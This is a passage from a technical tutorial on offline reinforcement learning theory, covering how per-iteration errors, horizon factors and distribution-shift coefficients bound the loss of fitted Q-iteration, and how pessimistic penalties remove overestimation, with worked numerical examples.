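Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace this result to a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee. Combining it with the value error of ε/(1−γ) gives

loss ≤ 2ε / (1−γ)²

One of the two horizon factors arises because an error in one backup affects the values computed in later backups. The other arises because the agent loses reward each time it repeats a wrong choice.

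The bound for the step from values to policy cannot be tightened in general. If both actions in the safe/risky problem had a learned value of 4.9, each would be off by 0.1. Breaking the tie in favour of risky would then lose 2, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.1/0.1.

The combined bound can still be too large to be informative. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards are between 0 and 1, and we have a million transitions and a class of a million functions with no approximation error. With 95% confidence, Chen and Jiang's formula limits the typical per-iteration error to 0.24. Multiplying this by 2/(1−γ)² = 200 gives a bound of 48 on the loss, although the loss cannot exceed 10. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 2.3 billion transitions, even without accounting for distribution shift.

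### When the loss reaches the squared horizon

Scherrer and Lesner show that the error of value iteration can actually scale with the squared horizon in the worst case. Their bound is 2γε/(1−γ)². It has an extra γ because they work with state values, and computing the greedy policy from state values takes one more discounted backup.

One example is a decision problem with an endless row of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 leads back to itself with zero reward. In any other state i, the agent can move down to state i−1 with zero reward or stay and receive a reward of −2ε(γ−γ^i)/(1−γ). Always moving is optimal, so every optimal value is zero. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the reward for staying is −0.018 in state 2 and −0.034 in state 3, and it approaches −0.18 as i increases.

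Value iteration starts from the correct values. In round k, the errors lower the value of state k by 0.01 and raise the value of state k+1 by 0.01. The next round's errors affect the states one place higher, adding to the discounted errors those states have just received from the states below. After many rounds, state k is undervalued by about 0.1 and state k+1 is overvalued by about 0.1.

In state k+1, moving leads to the undervalued state and appears to be worth 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. Staying also appears to be worth −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. The greedy policy may break the tie by staying, and it then loses about 0.18 at every step. Its total loss approaches 1.8, which equals 2γε/(1−γ)².

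In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer (2012) proves a similar result for any finite number of rounds k. He measures an error by the gap between its highest and lowest entries, so an error that is the same in every entry counts as zero. For every k, a problem with k+1 states and a single decision attains the bound exactly.

These examples depend on errors that keep moving from state to state. In Scherrer and Lesner's example the values never settle, and state k+1 swings from about 0.1 to about −0.1 between one round and the next. If the values do settle, one horizon factor disappears. The residual satisfies

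Q_k − TQ_k = ε_k + (TQ_{k−1} − TQ_k)

so its size is at most ‖ε_k‖ + γ‖Q_k − Q_{k−1}‖. When the iteration converges, the last term goes to zero and the residual is at most ε.

A small residual limits the loss directly. The greedy policy's learned value can exceed its true value by at most ε/(1−γ). The values learned for the optimal policy's actions can understate that policy's true value by at most the same amount. Since the greedy policy looks at least as good as the optimal one, its loss is at most

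2ε / (1−γ)

Slides by Munos give this bound for state values. Xie and Jiang prove a sharper version that keeps the signs of the errors and weights them by the state-action pairs each policy visits.

A Q-table trained on a fixed dataset always converges, so the bound with a single horizon factor applies to it. In the safe/risky problem, the true loss is 2. The bound with the squared horizon is 140, the bound with a single factor is 14, and the version that accounts for the signs of the errors is 7. That 7 comes entirely from overestimating the risky action. An uncertainty penalty makes such overestimates unlikely, which can remove a horizon factor from the bound.

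The linear bound holds only if ε is the error of the dataset operator at its own limit Q̂, which depends on the data. Bounding the error at Q* alone is easier, but the resulting bound on the policy's loss still has two horizon factors.

Fitted Q-iteration with a restricted function class may never converge, so Xie and Jiang study two methods that instead search the class directly for a function with a small estimated residual. Both have a loss bound with a single factor of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, removing one horizon factor from the loss bound removes two from the data requirement, a 10,000-fold reduction at γ = 0.99.

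### Following a sequence of policies

Scherrer and Lesner propose another way to remove the second factor. They keep value iteration as it is and change only how the agent uses the result. Each iteration gives a greedy policy, and the usual method follows the last one, π_k, forever. A non-stationary policy instead takes its first action from π_k, its second from π_{k−1}, and so on through the last m policies, then starts again from π_k.

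This helps because the value computed in round k estimates the return from such a sequence, in which the agent takes round k's greedy action once and then follows the choices of earlier rounds. Value iteration never evaluated repeating π_k forever. In the row of states, π_{k+1} stays in state k+1, but π_k would move down from there. An agent that follows the full sequence incurs the 0.18 once, not at every step.

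With m policies and many rounds, the bound on the loss approaches 2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)). At γ = 0.9 it takes the following values:

| Number of policies in the loop | Limit of the loss bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 180ε |
| 5 | 44ε |
| 10 | 27.6ε |
| 22 | 20ε |
| All policies since the start | 18ε |

Scherrer concludes from the last row that computing a near-optimal non-stationary policy is no harder than estimating the value of one fixed policy, for which errors already add up to ε/(1−γ).

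The method is not widely used. Xie and Jiang attribute this to its complexity, since at γ = 0.99 the agent would have to store and cycle through about 100 policies. It also does not reduce sampling errors that recur in every round. In the safe/risky problem, value iteration selects risky from the first backup onwards, so the later policies are all identical and cycling through them still loses 2.

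### Without a discount factor

Many tasks have no natural discount factor and aim for the highest long-run average reward per step. Without γ in the Bellman operator, the recursion becomes e_k ≤ ‖ε_k‖ + e_{k−1}. Earlier errors are no longer discounted, so K errors of size ε can add up to Kε. The estimated total reward from always playing risky is too high by 7 after ten backups and by 35 after fifty, although the error per step is still 0.7.

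Plain value iteration also loses its guarantee of convergence. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, cite an average-reward problem in which the loss of its policies never goes to zero. They restore a guarantee by pulling each new function back towards the starting one:

Q_k = (1−λ_k)·Q₀ + λ_k·(TQ_{k−1} + ε_k), with λ_k = k/(k+2)

If Q₀ is zero, this multiplies the result of each backup by 1/3 in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 3/5 in the third, so the shrinkage weakens as training continues.

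Leaving aside a factor for how well the data cover the problem, they prove that the loss in average reward after K rounds is at most

8·‖Q* − Q₀‖/(K+2) + (2K/3) · max ‖ε_k‖

where Q* now solves the average-reward version of the Bellman equation. The starting error fades only as 1/K, and the contribution of the per-iteration errors grows in proportion to K. There is consequently a best time to stop. With a starting distance of 10 and errors of 0.0001, the bound is lowest after about 1,093 rounds, at 0.146. After 10,000 rounds it has risen to 0.67. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss need not rise with it, but the guarantee gets worse with further training.

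Learning without a discount also requires more data. To bring the loss down to x, the number of rounds must grow as 1/x, and the error in each round must shrink as x². The range of the values grows with each round, which makes the regression harder. Lee and Ryu's data requirement grows as 1/x⁶. Subtracting the midpoint between the highest and lowest values in each round keeps the range bounded without changing the greedy policy, and reduces the requirement to 1/x⁴. With a discount, Chen and Jiang's requirement grows only as 1/x².

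## Distribution shift: which errors the sum counts

A per-iteration error at a state-action pair affects the learned policy only if the backups or the policy reach that pair. Regression keeps the average error under the data distribution μ small but can leave large errors at rare pairs. A concentrability coefficient limits how much larger the average error can be on the pairs the policy visits than under μ. For the same dataset, this coefficient can be close to 1 for one policy and infinite for another.

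### An average that hides large errors

The geometric sum measures each round's error by its largest entry. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, points out that learning methods such as least squares instead minimise an average error over the data. If a state-action pair makes up a share p of the data, a root-mean-square error of x allows an error of up to x/√p at that pair. If the pair never occurs in the data, its error can be arbitrarily large.

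In the safe/risky problem, the error of 0.7 per backup affects only 2 of the 10,002 transitions, so the root-mean-square error under μ is 0.7 × √(2/10,002), or about 0.0099. The fit is close on average under μ, but the greedy policy always plays risky, where the error is about 71 times as large.

### How transition matrices carry an error forward

Let P^π be the matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one state-action pair to the next under policy π. Multiplying a list of errors by P^π gives, for each pair, the expected error one step later. Let π_k be the greedy policy for Q_k. The optimal policy π* need not be greedy for Q_{k−1}, and π_{k−1} need not be optimal, so

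γP^{π*}(Q_{k−1} − Q*) ≤ TQ_{k−1} − TQ* ≤ γP^{π_{k−1}}(Q_{k−1} − Q*)

Adding ε_k and repeating this over K rounds gives two bounds. Leaving out the starting error, which fades as γ^K, they are

Q_K − Q* ≤ Σ γ^(K−k) · P^{π_{K−1}} P^{π_{K−2}} … P^{π_k} · ε_k

Q* − Q_K ≤ Σ γ^(K−k) · (P^{π*})^(K−k) · (−ε_k)

The discount weights are the same as in the max-norm sum, but the matrices now determine where each error counts. Overestimates affect the final values only along the paths of the greedy policies, and underestimates only along the path of the optimal policy.

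The agent then follows π_K and can lose reward at every step. A bound by Munos includes this effect. It holds separately at each state once the starting error has faded:

V* − V^{π_K} ≤ (I − γP^{π_K})^(−1) · Σ γ^(K−k+1) · [(P^{π*})^(K−k+1) + P^{π_K} P^{π_{K−1}} … P^{π_k}] · |ε_k|

The errors and matrices here are defined over states instead of state-action pairs. The inverse matrix equals I + γP^{π_K} + (γP^{π_K})² + …, which sums the final policy's discounted state visits. In each term, the agent follows π_K for some number of steps, then takes K−k+1 steps with either π* or the greedy policies in reverse order, and the error |ε_k| is evaluated at the state it reaches.

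Products of transition matrices only take averages. Replacing every |ε_k| by a common upper limit ε therefore gives back the max-norm bound, 2γε/(1−γ)².

### Changing the distribution

Averaged over the starting states, each route ends in some distribution ν, and its term becomes the average of |ε_k| under ν. Regression controls the average under μ instead. If ν(s,a) ≤ C · μ(s,a) for every pair, then

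average of ε_k² under ν ≤ C · average of ε_k² under μ

because no pair has more than C times its weight in the data. Taking square roots, the average absolute error under ν is at most √C times the root-mean-square error under μ. If one measures absolute errors on both sides, the factor is C itself.

Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, give a modern version of the argument for Q-functions. If C covers every route and no round has a root-mean-square error above ε, the expected loss from the starting states is at most

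4√C · ε / (1−γ)²

plus a term for the starting error. For the policy that always plays risky, the ratio is 10,002/2 = 5,001. Its square root is 70.7, and 70.7 × 0.0099 gives exactly the error of 0.7 that the average had hidden.

The data required grows in proportion to C. With C = 10, the earlier requirement of about 2.3 billion transitions for a loss bound of 1 becomes about 23 billion.

### Twenty choices in a row

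Suppose a behaviour policy chooses uniformly between left and right at each of 20 steps. If the state records all earlier choices, this policy reaches the last state-action pair of any given sequence with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. A policy that always follows that sequence reaches the pair with certainty, so the ratio there is 1,048,576. The error at that pair can exceed 10 even if the root-mean-square error over the data from that step is 0.01.

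The ratio is much smaller if different sequences lead to the same state. If every action leads back to a single state, each action makes up half the data at every step, and the ratio stays at 2. Jiang and Xie use such a problem to show the advantage of learning values over importance sampling, which reweights whole recorded trajectories. Importance sampling still multiplies the factors of 2 to get a million, because it doesn't account for all the trajectories passing through the same state.

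In an intermediate case, the state records only the step number and how many times the agent has gone left. An agent that alternates, starting with left, has gone left 10 times in its first 19 choices. The behaviour policy reaches the same state about 18% of the time, so the ratio for the last action is 11.4. For an agent that always goes left, the ratio is still 1,048,576.

### Which policies the data must cover

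Munos's bound requires ratios for each number of steps. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between μ and any distribution that a sequence of m policies can produce. A route of m steps can switch from the final policy to the other policies at m different points, so c(m) enters with a weight of m·γ^(m−1). Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, accordingly use a discounted average,

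(1−γ)² · Σ m · γ^(m−1) · c(m)

which tolerates large ratios at distant steps if they grow slowly. Doubling at every step is too fast. With γ = 0.9, step 20 has a weight of only 2.7%, but a ratio of a million there still contributes about 28,000. If the doubling continued forever, the sum would be infinite.

Chen and Jiang use a simpler all-policy coefficient. They call a distribution admissible if some policy, which may change from step to step, produces it at some step. C is the largest ratio of any admissible distribution to μ. Fitted Q-iteration needs such broad coverage because its greedy policies depend on the data, so we can't know in advance which states and actions they will reach.

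In some environments no dataset provides this coverage. A tree with two actions and 20 levels has 1,048,576 final branches. Any dataset gives at least one of them a share of at most 1/1,048,576, and there is a policy that always ends there. In other environments, C can be small even with an enormous number of states. Chen and Jiang describe an agent that sees images generated from a small number of hidden positions. A suitable mixture of policies then gives a C equal to the number of positions times the number of actions, however many images there are.

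The largest ratio can also exaggerate the problem if the policy rarely visits the pair with that ratio. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári) instead uses the expected squared ratio under μ. For a policy that plays risky 1% of the time, the largest ratio is 50 and the expected squared ratio is 1.48. The policy's true average error is 0.007, compared with a bound of 0.070 from the largest ratio and 0.012 from the expected squared ratio.

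The single-policy coefficient C* considers only the occupancy distribution of the optimal policy:

C* = max over (s,a) of d*(s,a) / μ(s,a)

In the safe/risky problem, C* is 1.0002 and the all-policy coefficient is 5,001. Plain Q-learning loses 2 despite the small C*, because the harmful error is an overestimate of an action that the optimal policy never takes. C* is relevant only for methods that prevent such overestimates.

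Li and colleagues, whose variance-based penalty appeared earlier, use a clipped version that caps the numerator at 1/S, where S is the number of states:

clipped C* = max over (s,a) of min{d*(s,a), 1/S} / μ(s,a)

The average error over visits cannot exceed the largest error at any visited state-action pair. Once every such pair has enough data, the average therefore stays small however often the optimal policy returns to one of them. The clipped coefficient is never larger than C* and can be much smaller if the optimal policy spends most of its time in a few states.

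These coefficients differ in the left-move-count problem. We assume that alternating is optimal, that all 20 steps count equally, and that each step is compared with the data from the same step. The cap is 1/210 because there are 210 states, whereas the optimal policy visits each state-action pair on its path with frequency 1/20.

| Coefficient | Policies the data must cover | Value |
|---|---|---|
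| Ratio at step m | Any sequence of m policies | 2^m |
| All-policy C | Any policy, at every step | 1,048,576 |
| Single-policy C* | The optimal policy | 11.4 |
| Clipped C* | The optimal policy, with frequencies capped at 1/S | 1.1 |

### When a backup leaves the function class

Coverage limits the damage from a given regression error, but the error itself may be large if the function class F cannot represent the target. In round k of fitted Q-iteration, the target is TQ_{k−1}, so F has to contain that function. Realizability does not guarantee this, because it only requires F to contain Q*, just as ordinary regression only requires the class to contain the true function. Bellman completeness does guarantee it, by requiring TQ to be in F for every Q in F.

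The two-state example in which the values grew without limit satisfies realizability but not completeness. Every function in its class gives the second state twice the value of the first. When the second state leads back to itself and γ = 0.9, a backup turns the values 1 and 2 into 1.8 and 1.8, which the regression can only approximate with a function in the class. The values grew even when each state had half the data, which keeps every density ratio at or below 2.

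Adding functions to F can make it incomplete, though it never breaks realizability. In the same example, a class containing only the zero function is complete, because the backup of zero is zero, but adding the function with values 1 and 2 makes it incomplete. Jiang and Xie note that this potential loss of completeness makes it hard to choose a function class for offline learning, since the usual remedy for a poor fit is a richer class. Munos and Szepesvári measure how far a class is from being complete by its inherent Bellman residual, the counterpart of the worst-case approximation error ε_F in Chen and Jiang's bound.

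Completeness holds automatically for a table. It also holds for linear functions of known features φ(s,a) if the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in φ:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a) · ψ(s′)

The backup of any function is then φ(s,a) multiplied by a fixed vector, so it is linear in φ. For classes that give all the states in a group the same value, Chen and Jiang prove that completeness holds exactly when those states have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group, so having equal optimal values is not enough.

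One might hope to avoid the problem by searching F directly for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation. The obvious method is to minimise the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) over the recorded transitions. On average, however, this difference squared equals

(Q − TQ)² + γ² · (variance of the best next value)

The second term penalises correct functions when transitions are random. Suppose an action has no reward and leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the action's correct value is 4.5, but the correct function receives a penalty of 0.81 × 25 = 20.25. An incorrect function that values both next states at 5 receives no penalty.

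One can estimate the variance with a second regression and subtract it, but that regression needs a function class that contains TQ for every Q in F. If that class is F itself, the requirement is completeness again. With deterministic transitions, the variance is zero, so realizability with good coverage is enough.

### Problems that no algorithm can solve efficiently

These failures might be faults of particular algorithms. Lower bounds rule this out by constructing families of problems that defeat every algorithm.

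Chen and Jiang show that a good function class cannot make up for poor coverage. Their environment is a tree with |A| actions at each node and a depth H of about 1/(1−γ). Every final branch gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one that does so with probability 1/2 + ε. Finding this branch takes on the order of |A|^H/ε² samples, or about 100 million for two actions, 20 levels and ε = 0.1.

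The learner may choose any data distribution or even explore freely, and its function classes satisfy both realizability and completeness. The problem is still hard because the all-policy coefficient is exponential in H for every data distribution. The size of the class does not explain the difficulty, since the logarithm of the number of candidate Q-functions is only 14.

They also conjectured that good coverage and realizability are not enough without a further condition such as completeness. They could not prove this, but they found that a learner with a realizable class of possible environments needs only C times the logarithm of the class's size in samples, up to factors for accuracy and horizon. Any proof therefore had to use an extremely large family of environments.

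Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, found such a family. Its problems have S states, two actions and an all-policy coefficient of at most 16. The learner knows that one of two functions is correct for every policy, not just the optimal one. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) transitions loses at least a constant times 1/(1−γ) on some problem in the family.

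Only the first decision matters. Action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward of 3γ/8 per step. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden "planted" subset of a large set of intermediate states. From a planted state, the agent moves to X, which gives a reward of 1 forever, or to Y, which gives nothing. From an unplanted state, it moves to Z or Y. The true problem belongs to one of two groups:

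| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

Half the data come from intermediate states, drawn uniformly. In both groups, a state drawn this way leads to X with probability 1/8, to Y with probability 1/2 and to Z with probability 3/8. The reward at Z would identify the group, but the dataset contains no transitions from Z. This does not violate the coverage condition, because only unplanted states lead to Z and no policy can reach those states from the start.

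The learner can therefore tell the groups apart only if it sees the same intermediate state more than once, for example once as the destination of action 2 and once in a transition from that state to its next state. With a million intermediate states and 100 transitions, the chance of any repeat is below 1%. Choosing the wrong first action loses about 1 when γ = 0.9.

Under fitted Q-iteration, both candidate functions would be consistent with the data. Suppose the true problem is in group A and the learner tries group B's function, which assigns every intermediate state a value of 1/2 in units of γ/(1−γ). One true backup gives 1/4 for planted states and 3/4 for unplanted ones. Their average is 1/2, so the regression returns the same wrong function. Completeness would require a function that separates planted from unplanted states, and the number of such functions grows exponentially with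 S.

The problem is hard because the dataset also includes states that no policy can reach. Without them, every intermediate state in the dataset would be planted, and one could identify the group from the frequency of X. Foster and colleagues call this effect over-coverage.

A second result shows that the difficulty does not depend on recording states that no policy visits. Even when a mixture of policies generates the data, the number of transitions must exceed a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). Learning is still infeasible if the state space, C and the horizon are all large.

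Other lower bounds assume linear value functions and a weaker kind of coverage. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites results in which learning takes exponentially many samples even though every policy's value function is linear in known features and the data cover every feature direction well. It gives these results, along with those of Foster and colleagues, as a reason to assume completeness.

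Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm by Xie and Jiang that needs realizability but not completeness, provided that P(s′|s,a)/μ(s′) is bounded for every possible transition. This condition excludes the hard problems, because their unplanted states lead to Z, which has no data. The condition is also demanding, because it applies even to transitions from states that no policy reaches.

### Continuous and function-valued actions

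With continuous actions, the usual coefficients are infinite even for well-spread data. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses a dose uniformly between 0 and 1. A greedy policy selects one exact dose, such as 0.37, which has probability zero under the behaviour policy. Haußmann and colleagues prove that every density-ratio coefficient of a deterministic policy is infinite when the recorded actions come from a continuous distribution.

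They replace the exact action with a small window around it, but only in the analysis, so the algorithm itself does not change. For a one-dimensional action, a window of radius σ and a data density of at least c, the ratio is at most 1/(2σc). The price is that the regression error may vary within the window. If it changes by at most L per unit of dose, the error at the chosen dose is at most

ε / √(2σc) + Lσ

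where ε is the root-mean-square error under the data. A wider window reduces the first term and increases the second. For c = 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the best radius is about 0.023, which gives a bound of 0.07. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of only about 22.

This trade-off slows learning as the number of action dimensions d grows. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss falls as N^(−1/(d+2)) with N transitions, compared with N^(−1/2) for finitely many actions. Halving the loss takes 4 times as much data with finitely many actions, 8 times with one continuous dimension and 256 times with six. If the errors also have smoothly changing slopes, the rate improves to N^(−2/(d+4)), and halving the loss with six dimensions takes 32 times as much data instead of 256.

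No learner can improve on these exponents in general. An earlier analysis, *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007), replaced the greedy choice with a search over a restricted set of policies. Its rate for one-dimensional actions was N^(−1/8), compared with N^(−1/3) for the new analysis.

The new rates still require a complete function class, data that cover all states and actions with some minimum density, and transitions that do not concentrate on individual states. If the transitions are deterministic, the analysis must also average over nearby states, which adds the number of state dimensions to d. The main results assume a new batch of data in every round, but Haußmann and colleagues show that a classical argument extends the error bounds to a single dataset of independent draws.

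Another way to avoid infinite ratios is to compare errors instead of frequencies. Jiang and Xie define a coefficient as the largest ratio between the mean squared error under a policy and under the data, over all errors that the function class can produce. Suppose every possible error is a straight-line function of the dose, and half the recorded doses are 0 and half are 1. A policy that gives a dose of 2 has an infinite density ratio because that dose never appears in the data. But the errors at 0 and 1 determine the error at 2, so the policy's squared error is at most 10 times the average squared error in the data.

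Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, extend this idea to actions that are entire curves or surfaces, such as the path of a robot arm or an intensity map for radiation therapy. Random functions have no ordinary probability density, and the smooth functions a policy selects may all lie some distance from anything in the data, so a window around the chosen action may contain no data.

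They compare the critic's error on the logged actions, e, with its error on the actions the policy could select, v. The critic is the fitted Q-function. Instead of a fixed ratio between the two errors, they require only

v ≤ C · e^ϑ, for some exponent ϑ between 0 and 1

where C is now the constant in this inequality. To guarantee it, they split an action function into components that range from slow to rapid variation. The data may contain little information about the rapid components as long as a smoothness penalty keeps the policy from relying on them.

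In their two-state example, an error in component j has a size of about j^(−9/4) on the logged actions and j^(−2) on the policy's actions. For component 10,000, these are 10^(−9) and 10^(−8). The second is 10 times the first, and this ratio grows without limit as j increases, so no finite coefficient exists. The inequality still holds with ϑ = 8/9, so a small error on the data guarantees a small error for the policy.

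The resulting loss falls as n^(−2/9), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of transitions, so halving it takes about 23 times as much data. Lin and colleagues measure this loss against the best policy in a fixed class of smooth policies. They reuse the same data in every round and allow for dependence between transitions from the same trajectory. The critics must still approximate the Bellman backups well, including at actions far from any in the data.

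## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty b(s,a) from every backup. If the penalty is at least as large as the error of the backup at every state-action pair, the learned values never exceed the true value of the learned policy. The learned policy's loss is then at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path, so errors at actions the optimal policy never takes do not affect the bound.

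### The argument for a single decision

In a problem with only one decision, the pessimistic learner chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound, r̂(a) − b(a). Suppose every estimate r̂(a) is within b(a) of the true mean r(a). Let a* be the best action and â the one the learner chooses. Then

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*) = [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)

r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≤ r̂(â) − b(â) ≤ r(â)

The second line holds because â has the highest lower bound and no lower bound exceeds the true mean. Together, the two lines bound the loss by 2b(a*). This proof appears in Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

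The penalties of the other actions do not appear in the result. If a learner instead picks the action â with the highest estimate, its loss also depends on the error at â, which could be any action. Jiang and Xie describe the loss as depending on the worst error over all actions when the learner uses point estimates, but only on the uncertainty about the best action when it uses lower confidence bounds.

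The factor of 2 arises because bad luck and the penalty can both lower the best action's score. Suppose the best action has a true mean of 0.8 and 25 recorded rewards, so its penalty is 1/√25 = 0.2. If those rewards average 0.6, its lower bound is 0.4. The learner then picks a well-recorded action that always gives 0.41 and loses 0.39, nearly twice the penalty.

The same reasoning works for whole policies. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) considers any value estimate V̂(π) that is no higher than the true value V(π) for every policy π. If π̂ is the policy with the highest estimate, its loss is

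V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises V̂, and the last is at most zero because V̂ is pessimistic. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which V̂ underestimates the optimal policy's value.

### Penalising each backup

With many steps, there are usually far too many policies to compute a lower bound for each. Jin and colleagues instead penalise individual backups. Their algorithm is for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the backup of the next step's values, subtracts the penalty b, and keeps the result between zero and the number of steps remaining. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so their sum can't exceed that number. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest resulting value. In a discounted problem, the learner repeats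 the penalised backup until the values settle at a fixed point Q̂.

The penalty has to be an uncertainty quantifier. This means that, with probability at least 1−δ over the possible datasets,

|(T̂Q̂)(s,a) − (TQ̂)(s,a)| ≤ b(s,a) for every state-action pair (s,a)

The inequality has to hold only at the Q̂ that the algorithm computes, not for every Q-function. Proving it still takes some care because Q̂ and T̂ come from the same data.

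The guarantee requires only a weak assumption about the dataset. Jin and colleagues assume that, given the recorded states and actions, the recorded rewards and next states come from the real process. The data collector may have chosen the actions in any way, even adaptively or adversarially, and may have left large parts of the problem unexplored.

For the safe/risky problem, the penalty is b = 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 differs from its mean by more than 1/√n with probability at most 2e^(−2), or about 0.27, so this penalty has a confidence of about 73% per pair. That is low, but in this problem the penalty is at least as large as the error for every dataset with these counts. The safe average is always exact. Two risky rewards can only average 0, 0.5 or 1, which are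 at most 0.7 from the true mean of 0.3, and the risky penalty is 0.707.

The safe penalty is 0.01, so the penalised rewards are 0.49 for safe and 0.293 for risky. Safe has the higher one, and the backups converge to

safe: 0.49 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.9

risky: 0.293 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.70

The greedy policy plays safe, which is optimal. Both values are now slightly below the true optimal values of 5 and 4.8, whereas without the penalty they were too high by 4.5 and 5.2.

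### Three sources of loss

To explain why this works in general, Jin and colleagues split the loss of a learned policy into three parts. They start from the difference between the true backup of Q̂ and Q̂ itself:

ι(s,a) = (TQ̂)(s,a) − Q̂(s,a)

A negative ι means that Q̂ is higher than its own true backup. In discounted form, and for a policy π̂ that is greedy with respect to Q̂, the loss from a given starting state is exactly the sum of

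- the spurious correlation, −Σ γ^t · ι(s_t,a_t), averaged over the paths of the learned policy
- the intrinsic uncertainty, Σ γ^t · ι(s_t,a_t), averaged over the paths of the optimal policy
- the optimisation error, Σ γ^t · [Q̂(s_t,π*(s_t)) − Q̂(s_t,π̂(s_t))], averaged over the paths of the optimal policy

The optimisation error here concerns the choice of actions and is unrelated to the optimisation error in regression. It cannot be positive for a greedy policy, since no action has a higher Q̂ than the greedy one.

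In the safe/risky problem the parts are as follows:

| | No penalty | b = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 7 | −0.1 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.1 |
| Optimisation error | −5 | 0 |
| Loss of the learned policy | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the learned policy chooses the risky action at every step. ι is −0.7 for that action, so this term contributes 7 over ten effective steps. The optimal policy chooses the safe action, for which ι is zero. The optimisation error is −5 because Q̂ rates the safe action 0.5 below the risky one at each step.

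Spurious correlation is the hardest of the three to control, because the same data determine both ι and the learned policy. Intrinsic uncertainty does not have this problem, since the optimal policy does not depend on the data.

The penalty removes the spurious correlation. Since Q̂ = T̂Q̂ − b at the fixed point,

ι = (TQ̂ − T̂Q̂) + b

If b is an uncertainty quantifier, the bracket lies between −b and b, so ι lies between 0 and 2b at every pair. The spurious correlation is then zero or negative wherever the learned policy goes. Only the intrinsic uncertainty can remain, and it is at most twice the sum of the penalties on the optimal policy's path. Jin and colleagues' main theorem is this bound for a task with H steps.

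### The discounted bound in full

The range for ι is equivalent to two inequalities:

TQ̂ − 2b ≤ Q̂ ≤ TQ̂

Both inequalities also hold if the learner replaces negative values with zero. The left one holds because the replacement can only raise Q̂, and the right one holds because TQ̂ is nonnegative when rewards and values are.

The right inequality shows that the learner does not overrate its own policy. Write V̂(s) for the largest Q̂ at s, which is the value of the greedy action π̂(s). Then

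V̂(s) ≤ r(s,π̂(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,π̂(s)) · V̂(s′)

The true value of the learned policy satisfies the same relation with an equals sign:

V^π̂(s) = r(s,π̂(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,π̂(s)) · V^π̂(s′)

Let D be the largest value of V̂ − V^π̂ over all states. Subtracting the second relation from the first gives V̂(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ γD at every state, including the one where the difference is D. So D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D is zero or negative. Therefore V̂ ≤ V^π̂ everywhere.

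The left inequality limits how much V̂ underrates the optimal policy. The greedy action has at least as high a Q̂ as the optimal one, so

V̂(s) ≥ Q̂(s,π*(s)) ≥ r(s,π*(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,π*(s)) · V̂(s′) − 2b(s,π*(s))

Subtracting this from the Bellman equation for V* cancels the reward:

V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2b(s,π*(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,π*(s)) · [V*(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The same inequality applies to the bracket at s′, then to the state after that, and so on. Each application adds another penalty from the optimal policy's path, with one more factor of γ:

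V*(s₀) − V̂(s₀) ≤ 2 · (expected sum of γ^t · b(s_t,a_t) when following π* from s₀)

The occupancy distribution d* gives the share of discounted visits to each pair, and these visits add up to 1/(1−γ). Averaging over the starting states and using V̂ ≤ V^π̂ gives

suboptimality ≤ 2/(1−γ) · (average of b under d*)

In the example, the optimal policy always plays safe, so the average penalty is 0.01. The bound is therefore 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2, while the actual loss is zero.

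The bound V̂ ≤ V^π̂ is also useful on its own, because it guarantees that the learned policy is worth at least its estimated value. The pessimistic learner estimates a value of 4.9 for a policy worth 5, whereas without the penalty it estimated 10 for a policy worth 3.

### Comparison with the unpenalised bound

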